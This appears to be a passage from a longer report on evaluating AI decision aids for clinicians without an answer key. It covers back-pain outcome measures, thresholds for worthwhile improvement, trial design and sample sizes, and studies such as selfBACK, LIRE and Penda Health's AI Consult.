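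An evaluator can also check whether an overseer's stated reasons affect the decision. Suppose an overseer advises against an injection because the trials found no clear benefit over a sham. The evaluator gives a similar overseer the same case, except that the trials now show a large, certain benefit. If overseers who use the aid give the same advice in both versions, the trial results were probably not their real reason. This test needs no answer key because it measures only whether the advice depends on the cited evidence. Some overseers may have other good reasons for advising against the injection, so the evaluator should compare groups rather than draw conclusions from one person.

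The evaluator can also take the aid away after the decision and ask the overseer to explain the case to a colleague or answer questions about it. Someone who copied the argument will struggle to say what would change their mind. Planting an error in the material also shows whether the overseer read it. These checks make copying harder to hide, but they can't show that a well-understood argument is correct. An overseer may study a one-sided AI summary closely, remember all of it, change their advice when the summary's evidence changes, and still be wrong because the summary left out a trial.

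## Patient outcomes and the dispute over which ones count

If an overseer's well-argued advice is wrong, patients who follow it should on average do worse than patients who get better advice. A pain specialist and a general internist who disagree about spinal injections can both accept that one group of patients reported less pain than another. An evaluator could therefore test an aid without an answer key by having some clinicians use it and others work without it, then comparing how their patients are doing months later.

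Evaluators who use patient outcomes don't have to say which decisions were right, but they must still decide what "doing well" means. Pain, movement and work don't always improve together. Researchers also disagree about how large an improvement has to be before it matters, and how long to wait before measuring it.

### What each measure captures

*Outcomes research in non-specific low back pain* (Stamm, Boesendorfer and colleagues, 2019) describes many of the usual instruments, most of which patients fill in themselves.

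| Measure | Scale | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Pain rating | 0 (no pain) to 10 (worst possible) | Intensity, often the average over the past week |
| Oswestry Disability Index | 0 to 100, higher is worse | How bad the pain is, and how far it interferes with washing and dressing, movement, sleep, sex, social life and travel |
| Roland-Morris Disability Questionnaire | 0 to 24, higher is worse | 24 statements about activities that back pain limits |
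| SF-12 and EQ-5D | Scores for overall health, higher is better | Quality of life, including problems unrelated to the back |
| Work | Days missed, current status or share of usual hours | Whether the patient can do their job |
| Opioid use | Whether, how often or how much | Reliance on strong painkillers |

A patient who gives up lifting, gardening and long drives may rate their pain at only 3 out of 10 because they avoid everything that hurts. The pain rating would not reflect this loss, but the disability questionnaires would measure at least part of it.

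Return to work matters to patients and their employers. *Clinically important outcomes in low back pain*, a 2005 review, argues that every day of earlier return is important for cost-effectiveness. But the measure doesn't apply to retired patients, and for others the return date also depends on the job and on sick pay. An accountant and a roofer with equally painful backs may go back months apart.

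Opioid use is even harder to interpret. A patient may take fewer tablets because the pain has eased or because the doctor has stopped prescribing them. If an aid discourages prescriptions, opioid use will probably fall whether or not patients feel better, so the evaluator also needs to look at pain and function.

### One group of patients, three success rates

The choice of measure can greatly change the result. In *Is pain relief enough?*, Szczepański, Koźba-Gosztyła and colleagues (2026) followed 134 patients in Poland who had surgery to relieve pressure on nerves in the lower back. A month later, the researchers used thresholds from earlier research to count how many patients had improved by a worthwhile amount on three measures.

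| Measure | Improvement required | Patients who achieved it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Leg pain, 0 to 10 | 1.5 points | 82 |
| EQ-5D | 0.10 points | 84 |
| Oswestry | 10 points | 55 |

Only 47% of the patients improved enough on all three measures (pain, quality of life and disability), although 94% did on at least one. Agreement between pairs of measures ranged from a kappa of 0.19 to 0.29. About 40% of patients improved in pain or quality of life but not in disability, and nobody improved in disability alone.

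Low agreement is partly expected because the questionnaires measure different things. Patients also tend to limit their movements in the first weeks after back surgery, which keeps disability scores high. Szczepański and colleagues tried stricter and looser thresholds, and agreement stayed low.

Pain relief was also a poor guide to satisfaction. Of the 31 dissatisfied patients, 12 had no leg pain left, but 22 still had moderate disability. When the researchers considered all the measures together, remaining disability, trouble with mobility, and anxiety or depression predicted dissatisfaction, while remaining pain did not. They measured everything at the same visit, so the result can't show what caused the dissatisfaction, but it suggests that an evaluator who measures only pain may miss something patients care about.

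### Attempts to agree on a common set

A core outcome set is a short list of outcomes that every study of a condition should measure, whatever else it measures. *A core outcome set for clinical trials on non-specific low back pain* (Chiarotto, Terwee and colleagues, 2014) gives two reasons for having one. Reviewers can't easily combine trials that measured different outcomes, and researchers who measure many outcomes may report only the favourable ones. If a useless treatment has a 5% chance of appearing to work on each of six unrelated outcomes, it has a 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, chance of appearing to work on at least one. Real outcomes are related, which lowers the figure, but the temptation to report selectively remains.

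An international panel proposed the first set of outcomes for back pain in 1998. Chiarotto and colleagues set out to update it with a steering committee of 18, including two patient representatives, and a Delphi study, in which participants answer several rounds of questionnaires anonymously and see the group's answers between rounds. In 2015 they produced a shorter list, and in 2018 they recommended instruments for measuring the outcomes on it. Other groups had meanwhile made their own sets.

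| Set | Intended use | Main areas |
|---|---|---|
| International panel, 1998 | Research | Pain, function, well-being, disability including lost work, satisfaction with care |
| International Consortium for Health Outcomes Measurement, 2015 | Ordinary care | Pain, disability, quality of life, work status, painkiller use |
| Chiarotto's group, 2015 and 2018 | Trials | Pain intensity, physical function, quality of life |
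| Dutch physiotherapy set, 2019 and 2021 | Primary care | Pain, activity, function, the patient's view of the treatment's effect |

Noblet, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Core outcome sets for spinal and associated limb, trunk, abdomen or pelvic pain*, found 13 papers on such sets, eight of them about the lower back alone. After merging related papers, they compared nine sets. All nine included physical function, eight included pain, and seven included work or school. Only five included psychological health, and only two included sleep. They listed painkiller use in two of the lower-back sets, and the question they quote is about non-narcotic painkillers.

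Noblet and colleagues write that there is no widespread consensus on using any one set. Eleven years earlier, Chiarotto and colleagues had called the 1998 proposal "widely adopted". Both may be right, since researchers can use some questionnaires from a set without accepting all of it. The 2025 review counted sets rather than the trials that used them, so it can't show how widely each one is used.

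These sets also come from expert opinion. The 2015 set for ordinary care came from 22 people, only one of whom was a patient. Noblet and colleagues scored each paper on how well its consensus process was conducted and reported. Scores ranged from 0.5 to 15 out of 16, with the 1998 proposal scoring 2 and the 2018 one scoring 15. A high score is a reason to trust the process, but another careful panel could still have chosen different outcomes. An evaluator who adopts a core set can compare results more easily with other studies, but also accepts the panel's judgement about what matters.

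### How much improvement is enough

In a large enough trial, a difference of 0.1 points on the pain scale could be statistically reliable but too small for anyone to notice. Researchers therefore compare results with a minimal important difference. Zhang, Xi and Huang (2023) explain in *The anchor design of anchor-based method* that the original 1989 definition was the smallest difference that patients perceive as beneficial and that would justify a change in treatment, if side effects and cost were not a problem. Spinal injections don't meet that condition because they are burdensome and, in rare cases, cause catastrophic harm. Someone could reasonably want a larger benefit from an injection than from an exercise leaflet.

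#### Asking patients

Anchor-based methods start from the patient's own opinion. Patients complete the questionnaire before and after treatment, and the second time they also say whether they feel worse, the same, a little better or much better. This rating is the anchor. The researcher can then calculate a threshold in several ways:

- the average change among patients who feel a little better
- that average minus the average change among patients who feel the same
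- the cut-off that best separates patients who feel better from those who don't.

The anchor depends on patients remembering how they felt weeks or months earlier. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 340 studies and found that 337 used subjective anchors of this general kind. Nearly half the studies didn't check whether the anchor was correlated with the questionnaire.

#### Using the spread of scores

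Distribution-based methods use the variation in scores instead of the patient's opinion. One common threshold is half a standard deviation. Another is the standard error of measurement, which estimates how far a score may be off because the questionnaire is imprecise:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

If pain ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points and a reliability of 0.90, the standard error of a single rating is 2 × √0.10, or about 0.63 points. An improvement is the difference between two ratings, each with its own error, so Peipert, Cella and Hays (2024), in *Significant individual change should be used as a lower bound*, multiply the standard error by √2, and by 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level. A patient's rating must therefore fall by about 1.75 points before measurement error becomes an unlikely explanation. A threshold of half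 a standard deviation would be 1 point.

None of these figures shows what patients value, so the US Food and Drug Administration regards distribution-based methods as insufficient on their own. Peipert and colleagues would use these methods to set a minimum, so that researchers don't mistake noise for improvement in a patient. They also accept a significance level less strict than 5% where missing a real improvement would be worse than counting a false one.

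#### Published values for back pain

A consensus paper, *Interpreting change scores for pain and functional status in low back pain* (2008), proposed that an individual patient's improvement is meaningful if it reaches 30% of the starting score. A patient who starts at 8 out of 10 needs to improve by 2.4 points, and one who starts at 4 needs to improve by 1.2. The paper described its values as "not the final answer", and later work has used many other values.

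The table compares the 2005 review with four later papers. *Acupuncture for Low Back Pain* and *Effect of Tai Chi alone or as additional therapy* are reviews that took thresholds from earlier research. *A comparison between the low back pain scales* calculated its own thresholds from patients with herniated discs. *COMParative Early Treatment Effectiveness between physical therapy and usual care* is a trial plan that gives values for acute pain.

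| Source | Pain (0–10) | Oswestry (0–100) | Roland-Morris (0–24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Clinically important outcomes in low back pain* | 3.5 acute, 2.5 chronic | 10 | 3.5 |
| *Acupuncture for Low Back Pain* | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| *A comparison between the low back pain scales* | 1.7 | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| *Effect of Tai Chi alone or as additional therapy* | 1.2 | 14.3 | 2.5 |
| *COMParative Early Treatment Effectiveness* | 2 | 6 (modified version) | None given |

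The Tai Chi review has the lowest threshold for pain and the highest for the Oswestry, so a source with a low threshold on one scale may have a high one on another. Szczepański and colleagues cite an even wider range for the Oswestry in spine surgery, from 4 to 20 points. The threshold can also depend on how patients record pain. The acupuncture review required 2 points when patients chose a number, but the equivalent of 1.5 when they marked a line.

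The choice of threshold can change a review's conclusion. The Tai Chi review found an average reduction in pain of 1.27 points and called it clinically meaningful because its threshold was 1.2. With a 2-point threshold, the same reduction would not have qualified. In the trial review behind the BMJ guideline on injections, ten of the twelve main intervals ruled out a benefit of 1.5 cm. All twelve would have ruled out 2 cm, but only eight would have ruled out 1.2 cm.

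#### Why the values differ

Some of the spread reflects real differences between patients. *Pain relief that matters to patients*, a review of 37 studies of acute pain in general, found thresholds from 8 to 40 mm on a 100 mm scale. Patients' starting pain explained part of the variation, and the review concluded that no single value would be meaningful.

The calculation itself is another cause. Vach and Saxer (2024), in *Anchor-based minimal important difference values are often sensitive to the distribution*, argue that a threshold shouldn't depend on how much the patients in the study happened to improve, because researchers will later use it to judge other treatments. Most methods fail this test. Suppose that patients who improve by 1 to 4 points all say they feel "a little better". A weak treatment and a strong one produce different numbers of patients at each level:

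| Improvement (points) | Weak treatment, patients | Strong treatment, patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 30 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 |
| **Average, used as the threshold** | **2.0** | **3.0** |

Patients in both studies use the same words for the same amount of improvement, but the second study's threshold is 50% larger than the first's.

Vach and Saxer simulated studies of 123 patients under 16 distributions of improvement and compared six methods of calculating a threshold. Five gave thresholds that shifted with the distribution. When individual changes had a standard deviation of 2, the threshold from the method that looks for the best cut-off rose from less than 1 point to more than 5 as average improvement rose from 0 to 6. Three of the five are the traditional methods listed above, which account for 89% of published calculations based on change scores.

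The sixth method, which estimates the change at which half of patients say they have improved, gave about 2.5 points every time. The simulation's settings affect the size of the shifts but not the reasoning behind them. Vach and Saxer do not call the sixth method correct, since a researcher who always set the threshold at 10 would also pass their test. Evaluators therefore need to know which patients and which method produced a threshold before they borrow it.

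### Average change or the number who improve

Suppose patients' pain falls by an average of 1.5 points when clinicians work without an aid and by 2.5 points when they use one. Individual changes are normally distributed in both groups, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The difference between the averages is 1 point, which is below a threshold of 1.5 points.

The evaluator could instead count the patients who improve by at least 2 points, often called responders. Without the aid, 2 points is 0.5 above the average, or 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.2 standard deviations, so 42% of patients reach it if improvement is normally distributed. With the aid, 2 points is 0.2 standard deviations below the average, so 58% reach it. The aid therefore adds roughly one responder for every six patients, which sounds like a success.

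| Improvement required (points) | Without the aid (%) | With the aid (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 73 | 15 |
| 2 | 42 | 58 | 16 |
| 3 | 27 | 42 | 15 |
| 5 | 8 | 16 | 8 |

#### The case for averages

An average uses every patient's full score, while a count of responders treats an improvement of 1.9 points as a failure and one of 2.0 as a success, although the pain scale can't reliably measure so small a difference. The count also depends on the cut-off. The gap in the example is largest at 2 points because that is halfway between the two averages, and an evaluator who had already seen the results could choose that cut-off to get the largest gap.

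Responder counts are also easy to misread. The figures of 58% and 42% would result if the aid gave every patient exactly 1 extra point. The additional responders would then be the 16% of patients who would have improved by between 1 and 2 points without the aid. The figures therefore don't mean that the aid gave 16% of patients a 2-point benefit.

#### The case for counting responders

A patient wants to know the chance of a noticeable improvement, which an average alone doesn't show. Comparing the average difference with a minimal important difference can also be a mistake, because many of these thresholds describe how much one person must change between two dates, including any improvement that would have happened anyway. The 1-point difference in the example excludes that improvement, so requiring it to reach the threshold is stricter than requiring one person's total change to reach it.

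The test is even harder to pass for an oversight aid, which changes only some decisions. If an aid leads to better treatment for 30 of 100 patients and each of those 30 gains 2 points, the average gain across all 100 is only 0.6 points. That is below every pain threshold in the table of published values, even though the gain was worthwhile for each patient who had it.

Neither calculation shows whether the aid is worth using. An average gain of 1 point may justify a free prompt on a doctor's screen but not a course of injections. The evaluator should report the average difference with its uncertainty, the number of responders at several cut-offs, and the number of patients who got worse. In the example, the share of patients whose pain increased falls from 27% to 16%, a change that a count of responders leaves out.

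#### A trial with both results

The same split occurred in a trial of selfBACK, an AI-based app that gives people with back pain weekly advice on exercise and activity. Sandal, Bach and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of App-Delivered, Tailored Self-management Support for Adults With Lower Back Pain*, randomly assigned 461 adults in Denmark and Norway to usual care with or without the app. They measured disability on the Roland-Morris scale three months later.

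| | Usual care | Usual care and app |
|---|---|---|
| Average improvement (points) | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Improved by at least 4 points (%) | 39 | 52 |

The adjusted difference between the groups was 0.79 points (95% interval 0.06 to 1.51), which was small compared with the 2 points the trial was designed to detect. However, about one additional person in seven improved by at least 4 points. Sandal and colleagues concluded that the clinical significance was uncertain.

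The gap in responder rates is also larger than the averages suggest. If changes had followed a normal distribution with the reported standard deviation of 4.5, about 41% and 47% of participants would have improved by at least 4 points, a gap of 6 percentage points instead of 13. The extra gap could be due to chance, or the app may have helped some people much more than others. Participants also knew whether they had the app, which may have influenced their answers.

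### Improvement that would have happened anyway

Patients who received only usual care in the selfBACK trial improved by 3 points, and 39% of them counted as responders. Their treatment may explain some of this, and natural recovery probably contributed too, since many episodes of back pain ease with time.

A third reason is regression to the mean. Back pain varies from week to week, and people tend to seek care or join a study when it is unusually bad, so their next score will probably be closer to their usual level. The selfBACK trial accepted only people who scored at least 6 on the Roland-Morris scale and excluded 235 who scored lower. Some who qualified on a bad day would have scored lower a few weeks later without any help.

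The size of this effect depends on how closely scores at two dates are related. If average pain in a population is stable and has the same spread at both dates,

expected later score = population average + correlation × (first score − population average)

Suppose the average pain score in the population is 5, the correlation between earlier and later scores is 0.6, and a clinic enrols patients with an average score of 8. Their expected later score is 5 + 0.6 × 3 = 6.8, so pain falls by 1.2 points without treatment. If natural recovery lowers the score by another point, the total fall is 2.2 points, and the average patient passes a 2-point threshold.

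A hospital that introduced an aid and measured only the patients who came afterwards could easily credit the aid with improvements caused by natural recovery and regression to the mean. In the selfBACK trial, an evaluator without a comparison group would have seen a 3.7-point improvement with the app, but only about a fifth of it was due to adding the app. Random assignment deals with the problem because natural recovery and regression to the mean should affect both groups about equally.

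### When to measure

Natural recovery can also make a real difference between treatments disappear. If pain falls from 7 to 3 within a month after an injection but takes a year to reach 3 without one, an evaluator who measures at one month finds a benefit of about 4 points, and one who measures at a year finds none. Both measurements are accurate. Whether relief 11 months sooner justifies the injection depends on the patient, as did the choice about spinal surgery in the previous section.

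The best time to measure also differs between outcomes. Szczepański and colleagues cite a large American study in which patients with herniated discs achieved about 96% of their eventual pain relief within three months of surgery. Disability scores take longer to stabilise. In a registry of 3,073 patients who had back surgery, 23% switched from success to failure or from failure to success on the Oswestry Disability Index between three months and one year. Swedish registry results differed by less than 2 percentage points between one and two years. A one-month result therefore favours treatments that relieve pain quickly, while a one-year result allows more time for function to improve.

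Core outcome sets offer limited guidance on how often to measure outcomes. Only three of the 13 papers in the review by Noblet and colleagues gave a frequency. The 2015 set for ordinary care specifies results at six months, one year and two years.

### When patients' standards change

A pain rating also depends on what the patient compares the pain with. Someone may rate their back pain at 7 because it is the worst pain they have known. After a severe flare-up, they may rate the same pain at 5, so their score improves by 2 points although the pain hasn't changed. The opposite can happen when a patient recovers enough to play football again and starts to mind twinges they once ignored. Researchers call such changes response shift.

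If patients' standards for rating pain change equally in both groups, the comparison is still fair. But the aid itself may change them in only one group. Suppose it prompts clinicians to explain that back pain often comes and goes and rarely signals damage. Patients may then worry less and give the same sensation a lower number. Some people would count this as a real benefit because the patients suffer less. Others would say the aid changed how patients use the scale.

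An evaluator can ask patients at follow-up to rate their original pain again by their present standards, but this again raises the problem of memory. Walking tests and records of days worked depend less on how patients use a pain scale, but Stamm and colleagues note that performance tests often cover only specific movements and miss much of what patients struggle with in daily life.

### What to fix in advance

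An evaluator with three outcomes, two follow-up dates, one comparison of averages and three cut-offs for responders has 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 results to choose from. Publishing a plan before the data arrive removes most of that freedom. For an aid that helps clinicians decide about spinal injections, the plan should state:

1. **The main outcome and questionnaire**, for example disability on the Oswestry, with pain, work and opioid use as secondary outcomes.
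2. **The main follow-up date**, and any earlier dates that the evaluator will report.
3. **The main calculation**, either a difference in averages or a count of responders at a stated cut-off.
4. **The smallest worthwhile result**, with the source of the threshold and the kind of patients it came from.
5. **The treatment of incomplete data**, including patients who drop out or have surgery before the follow-up date.
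6. **The harms and burdens** that the evaluator will report whatever the main result.

Such a plan prevents the evaluator from choosing a favourable result afterwards, but people can still reject the plan because they weigh the same results differently. Suppose an aid halves the number of injections, and patients have slightly more pain at one month, the same pain and disability at a year, and fewer procedures. Someone who agrees with the BMJ panel would probably see a success, because patients avoided a burden without lasting harm. Someone closer to the pain societies might see a month of avoidable pain.

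If patients do better after injections than with usual care, we still don't know how much of the benefit a sham injection would have produced. Group results also don't show which individual decisions were right. A patient who improves after declining an injection might have improved just as much with one, and the evaluator can never observe both outcomes in the same person.

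## Trials that compare decisions with and without the aid

In a trial of an oversight aid, the evaluator randomly assigns whether the clinician has the aid, and the clinician still chooses the treatment. If patients whose clinicians had the aid do better by more than chance would explain, the aid is probably the reason.

### What to randomise

In a trial randomised by case, a computer decides at random, for each patient, whether the clinician sees the advice. Each clinician works both with and without the aid, so differences in skill between clinicians don't distort the comparison. But clinicians also learn from the advice. A doctor who reads on Monday that worn discs are common in people without pain will still know it on Tuesday, when the computer withholds the advice. This spill-over makes the two groups more alike, so the trial underestimates the aid's effect.

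If the evaluator randomises clinicians, what each one learns stays on the right side of the comparison, although colleagues may still talk to each other. Randomising whole clinics prevents most of that too, but it makes the result less precise, because patients of the same clinic tend to resemble each other. The usual correction is

design effect = 1 + (patients per group − 1) × intraclass correlation

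where a group is one clinician's or one clinic's patients, and the correlation is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between groups. With a correlation of 0.005, a trial with 90 patients per clinician needs about 1.4 times as many patients as one that randomises individuals. With 2,400 patients per clinic, it needs 13 times as many.

Clinicians will know whether they have the aid, but the raters who score the results shouldn't. Hiding the assignment from raters can be difficult. For example, if the aid makes clinicians write longer notes, a rater may guess who had it.

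### How the effect gets diluted

An aid helps a patient only if the clinician sees the advice and changes a decision, the patient receives different treatment, and that treatment works better. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* described a case where all of this may have happened. A clinician in Nairobi heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and credited an AI tool with helping her. She said she would have missed the sound on any other day. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started the child on medication.

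Most consultations are less dramatic. The aid has nothing to add, the clinician ignores it, or the patient would have recovered anyway. Suppose the aid changes a share *c* of decisions, and each change improves the patient's outcome by *d* standard deviations. The average effect across all patients is *c* × *d*, and the number of people needed in each arm of the trial is about

15.7 / (*c* × *d*)²

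This gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80%. If *d* is 0.3:

| Share of decisions changed | Average effect (standard deviations) | People needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 174 |
| Half | 0.15 | 698 |
| A quarter | 0.075 | 2,791 |
| One in ten | 0.03 | 17,444 |

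Halving the share of decisions that the aid changes quadruples the number of people a trial needs. Anything else that halves the average benefit does the same. If the aid changes one decision in ten but only half of those patients follow the new advice, each arm needs about 70,000 people. If they all follow it but three in ten of the changes each do as much harm as a good one does good, each arm needs about 109,000. Randomising clinicians or clinics instead of patients multiplies these numbers by the design effect.

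An evaluator can reduce the number of patients needed by running the aid in both groups but showing its advice in only one, then comparing only the patients it flagged. If the aid flags one patient in ten and clinicians act on every flag, 174 flagged patients per group are enough. Finding them takes about 1,740 patients per group, instead of the 17,400 needed to compare all patients.

### Members of the public with chatbots

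Advice can also fail to influence a decision. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use one of three chatbots or any source they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a health website. Participants read cases, such as a student who develops a terrible headache at the cinema. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they were considering. Each group gave 600 responses.

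| | Named a relevant condition (%) | Chose the right action (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot given the whole case | 91 to 99 | 49 to 65 |
| Chatbot in conversation with a participant | 66 to 73 | Not measured |
| Participant after the conversation | Under 35 | Under 45 |

Participants with a chatbot chose the right action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

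Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16, the participant's opening message left out information that the chatbot needed. Two people described almost the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. The chatbot told that person to seek emergency care and advised the other to lie down in a dark room. Participants also struggled to pick out the relevant suggestions. Across all the conversations, 34% of the conditions that chatbots mentioned were relevant, compared with 39% of those that participants listed in their final answers.

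The chatbots date from 2024 and are weak by present standards, so the percentages are probably out of date. A better model might ask whether the headache came on suddenly. The trial is still useful because it shows that the chatbots' own scores would have given a very misleading estimate of how much they helped. Simulated patients didn't solve this problem. A language model playing the participant named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and its results on each case did not predict how real people did.

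This trial's answer key came from three doctors, who rewrote each case until they all agreed on the right action. This removed the kind of case that experts disagree about. The participants weren't ill, so there were no patient outcomes to compare.

### Prevalence figures in spine reports

The largest trial of an aid for back pain measured the care that patients received. In *The Effect of Including Benchmark Prevalence Data of Common Imaging Findings*, Jarvik, Meier and colleagues (2020) added text to lower-back scan reports to show how common various findings are among people of a similar age who have no back pain. The trial, known as LIRE, tested whether doctors who read this text would then order less spine care, as smaller observational studies had suggested.

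The researchers randomised clinics because they expected doctors to pass the information on to colleagues. They used a stepped-wedge design, in which every clinic starts without the aid and switches to it at a randomly assigned time. The 98 clinics, in four American health systems, each received one of five starting dates, six months apart. The analysis covered 238,886 patients.

The main outcome was the amount of spine care in the following year, measured in relative value units, a standard American measure of doctors' services. The median was 3.53 units with the text and 3.56 without it, a difference of −0.7% (95% interval −2.9% to 1.5%). The trial had an 89% chance of detecting a 5% reduction, and the interval rules out a reduction that large. This is good evidence that the text made little difference to the amount of care in these health systems.

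Opioid prescriptions were a secondary outcome. Within a year, primary care doctors in the trial prescribed opioids to 36.2% of patients with the text and 37.0% of those without it. This difference, about one patient in 125, was barely statistically significant. But opioid prescribing was falling across the United States, and in a stepped-wedge trial the patients with the aid tend to come later. Jarvik and colleagues adjusted for this trend but accept that it may still have some influence on the result. When they included prescriptions from other doctors, the figures were 47.1% and 47.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those doctors had not received the text, so including their prescriptions may have diluted a real effect, or there may have been no effect to begin with.

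The researchers checked that the text appeared in the reports, but medical records don't show whether anyone read it. They did not ask patients about pain or function, because that might have made such a large trial unworkable. Deaths and emergency visits did not increase, which is some reassurance that the text did not cause serious undertreatment.

A large fall in spine care would also have been hard to interpret, because relative value units don't distinguish necessary injections from unnecessary ones and the researchers didn't know why doctors had ordered the scans.

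### AI Consult in Kenya

Two large studies of AI Consult measured both clinicians' decisions and patients' health. The tool is part of the electronic record at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. As the clinician types, a language model (GPT-4o in both studies) checks the entries in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red signal but can then ignore it.

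| | Study published in 2025 | Trial published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 106 | 103 |
| Size | Nearly 40,000 visits | 9,691 patients |
| Clinicians' decisions | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool | Odds of a better rating about 1.7 times as high with the tool, for both diagnosis and treatment plan |
| Patients' health | 3.8% not feeling better after eight days with the tool, 4.3% without | Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without |

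Neither difference in patients' health was statistically significant.

#### The first study

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians used the written records to score a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

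The physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, with kappas of 0.22 to 0.29. Random scoring mistakes would make the benefit look smaller than it was. But clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes (about 600 characters by the end, compared with 490), and if raters trusted fuller notes more, the benefit would look larger than it was. OpenAI's models also scored the visits, and their scores showed a bigger reduction in treatment errors than the physicians' did, at 19% to 22%. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be because a language model had already checked the same notes through AI Consult.

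At first the tool changed few decisions. The system generated alerts for clinicians without the tool but kept them hidden, so the researchers could compare the groups. Between 35% and 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. The tool reduced treatment errors by 4% in the first month and by 13% in the following seven weeks.

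The hidden alerts also made it possible to compare only flagged visits. Among visits with a red alert about the diagnosis, diagnostic errors were 31% lower with the tool, about twice the reduction across all visits. However, the flagged visits in the two groups may not be comparable, because clinicians with the tool learned to avoid alerts. The share of their visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, so the visits that were still flagged may have been harder than the flagged visits in the group without the tool. The same learning would have spoiled a trial that randomised by case.

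The published figures imply that about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% of visits with it contained a treatment error. Yet only about 4% of patients who answered a follow-up call were not feeling better. Most of the errors therefore can't have stopped patients from feeling better within eight days, though some may have caused harm that took longer to appear. Fewer than four in ten patients answered the call, which adds to the uncertainty.

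Patients' behaviour could even make better care look worse. Of the patients who received a medicine the raters judged inappropriate, 7.9% went elsewhere for more care, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Some patients may have gone elsewhere because they expected a drug they didn't need. If an evaluator counted visits to other clinics as failures, an aid that prevented unnecessary prescriptions could score badly.

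#### The later trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested the tool again, with treatment failure as the main outcome. Treatment failed if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants telephoned patients after 3 and 14 days. Six Kenyan family physicians then decided which events counted as failures, without knowing who had used the tool.

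Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool and 94 of 4,654 without it. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, and another had 90 with it and 585 without.

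An invented example shows how this can happen. The aid cuts failures by a quarter in both clinics, but more of its patients attend the clinic with the higher failure rate:

| | Failures with the aid | Failures without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic X | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic Y | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The adjusted estimate is therefore the better guide, and results at 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. The researchers estimate that the tool's effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, but the trial can't confirm it. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. To detect a fall from 2% to 1.5% under similar assumptions, they would have needed about 16,000 patients in each arm, more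 than three times as many as they had.

Spill-over may have reduced the difference. Clinicians in the two groups worked in the same buildings, and a configuration error briefly gave some of the control group access to the tool. The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, so some control clinicians had probably used the tool already and remembered what they had learned from it.

The better ratings for diagnosis and treatment plans may partly reflect the AI's text, because clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the record. When Agweyu and colleagues counted specific actions, such as diagnosing high blood pressure or prescribing the correct antibiotic for a fever, they found no clear improvement, although several of these comparisons involved few patients. The physicians rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians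 followed 20% of these alerts fully and 57% in part.

Two summaries of the trial give different impressions, but both are defensible because they report different outcomes. The paper's abstract concludes that the tool was safe but did not reduce treatment failure, the main outcome. A news item from NIHR Birmingham BRC, one of the institutions involved, reports a secondary outcome in its headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026).

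### The outcome of the option not chosen

Comparing patients' average health doesn't show whether the aid reduced wrong decisions. Counting those requires knowing what would have happened under the other option. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcome the evaluator can see.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) partly solved this problem in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* They showed that an evaluator can measure how much an aid changes the error rate without knowing the rate with or without the aid. Their method defines errors by what would happen to a person without the intervention. An error is either a missed case, where someone does badly after the intervention is withheld, or a needless intervention, where someone who receives it would have done well anyway.

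The evaluator randomises whether the decision maker sees the AI's advice. In an invented trial of spinal injections with 1,000 patients in each group:

| | Without the advice | With the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Not injected, did badly | 150 | 180 |
| Not injected, did well | 450 | 520 |
| Injected | 400 | 300 |

1. Count the missed cases. They rise from 150 to 180, an increase of 30.
2. Count the patients who did well without an injection. They rise from 450 to 520, an increase of 70.
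3. Because of the randomisation, each group should contain about the same number of patients who would do well without an injection. If 70 more of them avoided one, 70 fewer must have had one needlessly.
4. Add the two changes. Errors fall by 70 − 30 = 40 per 1,000 patients.

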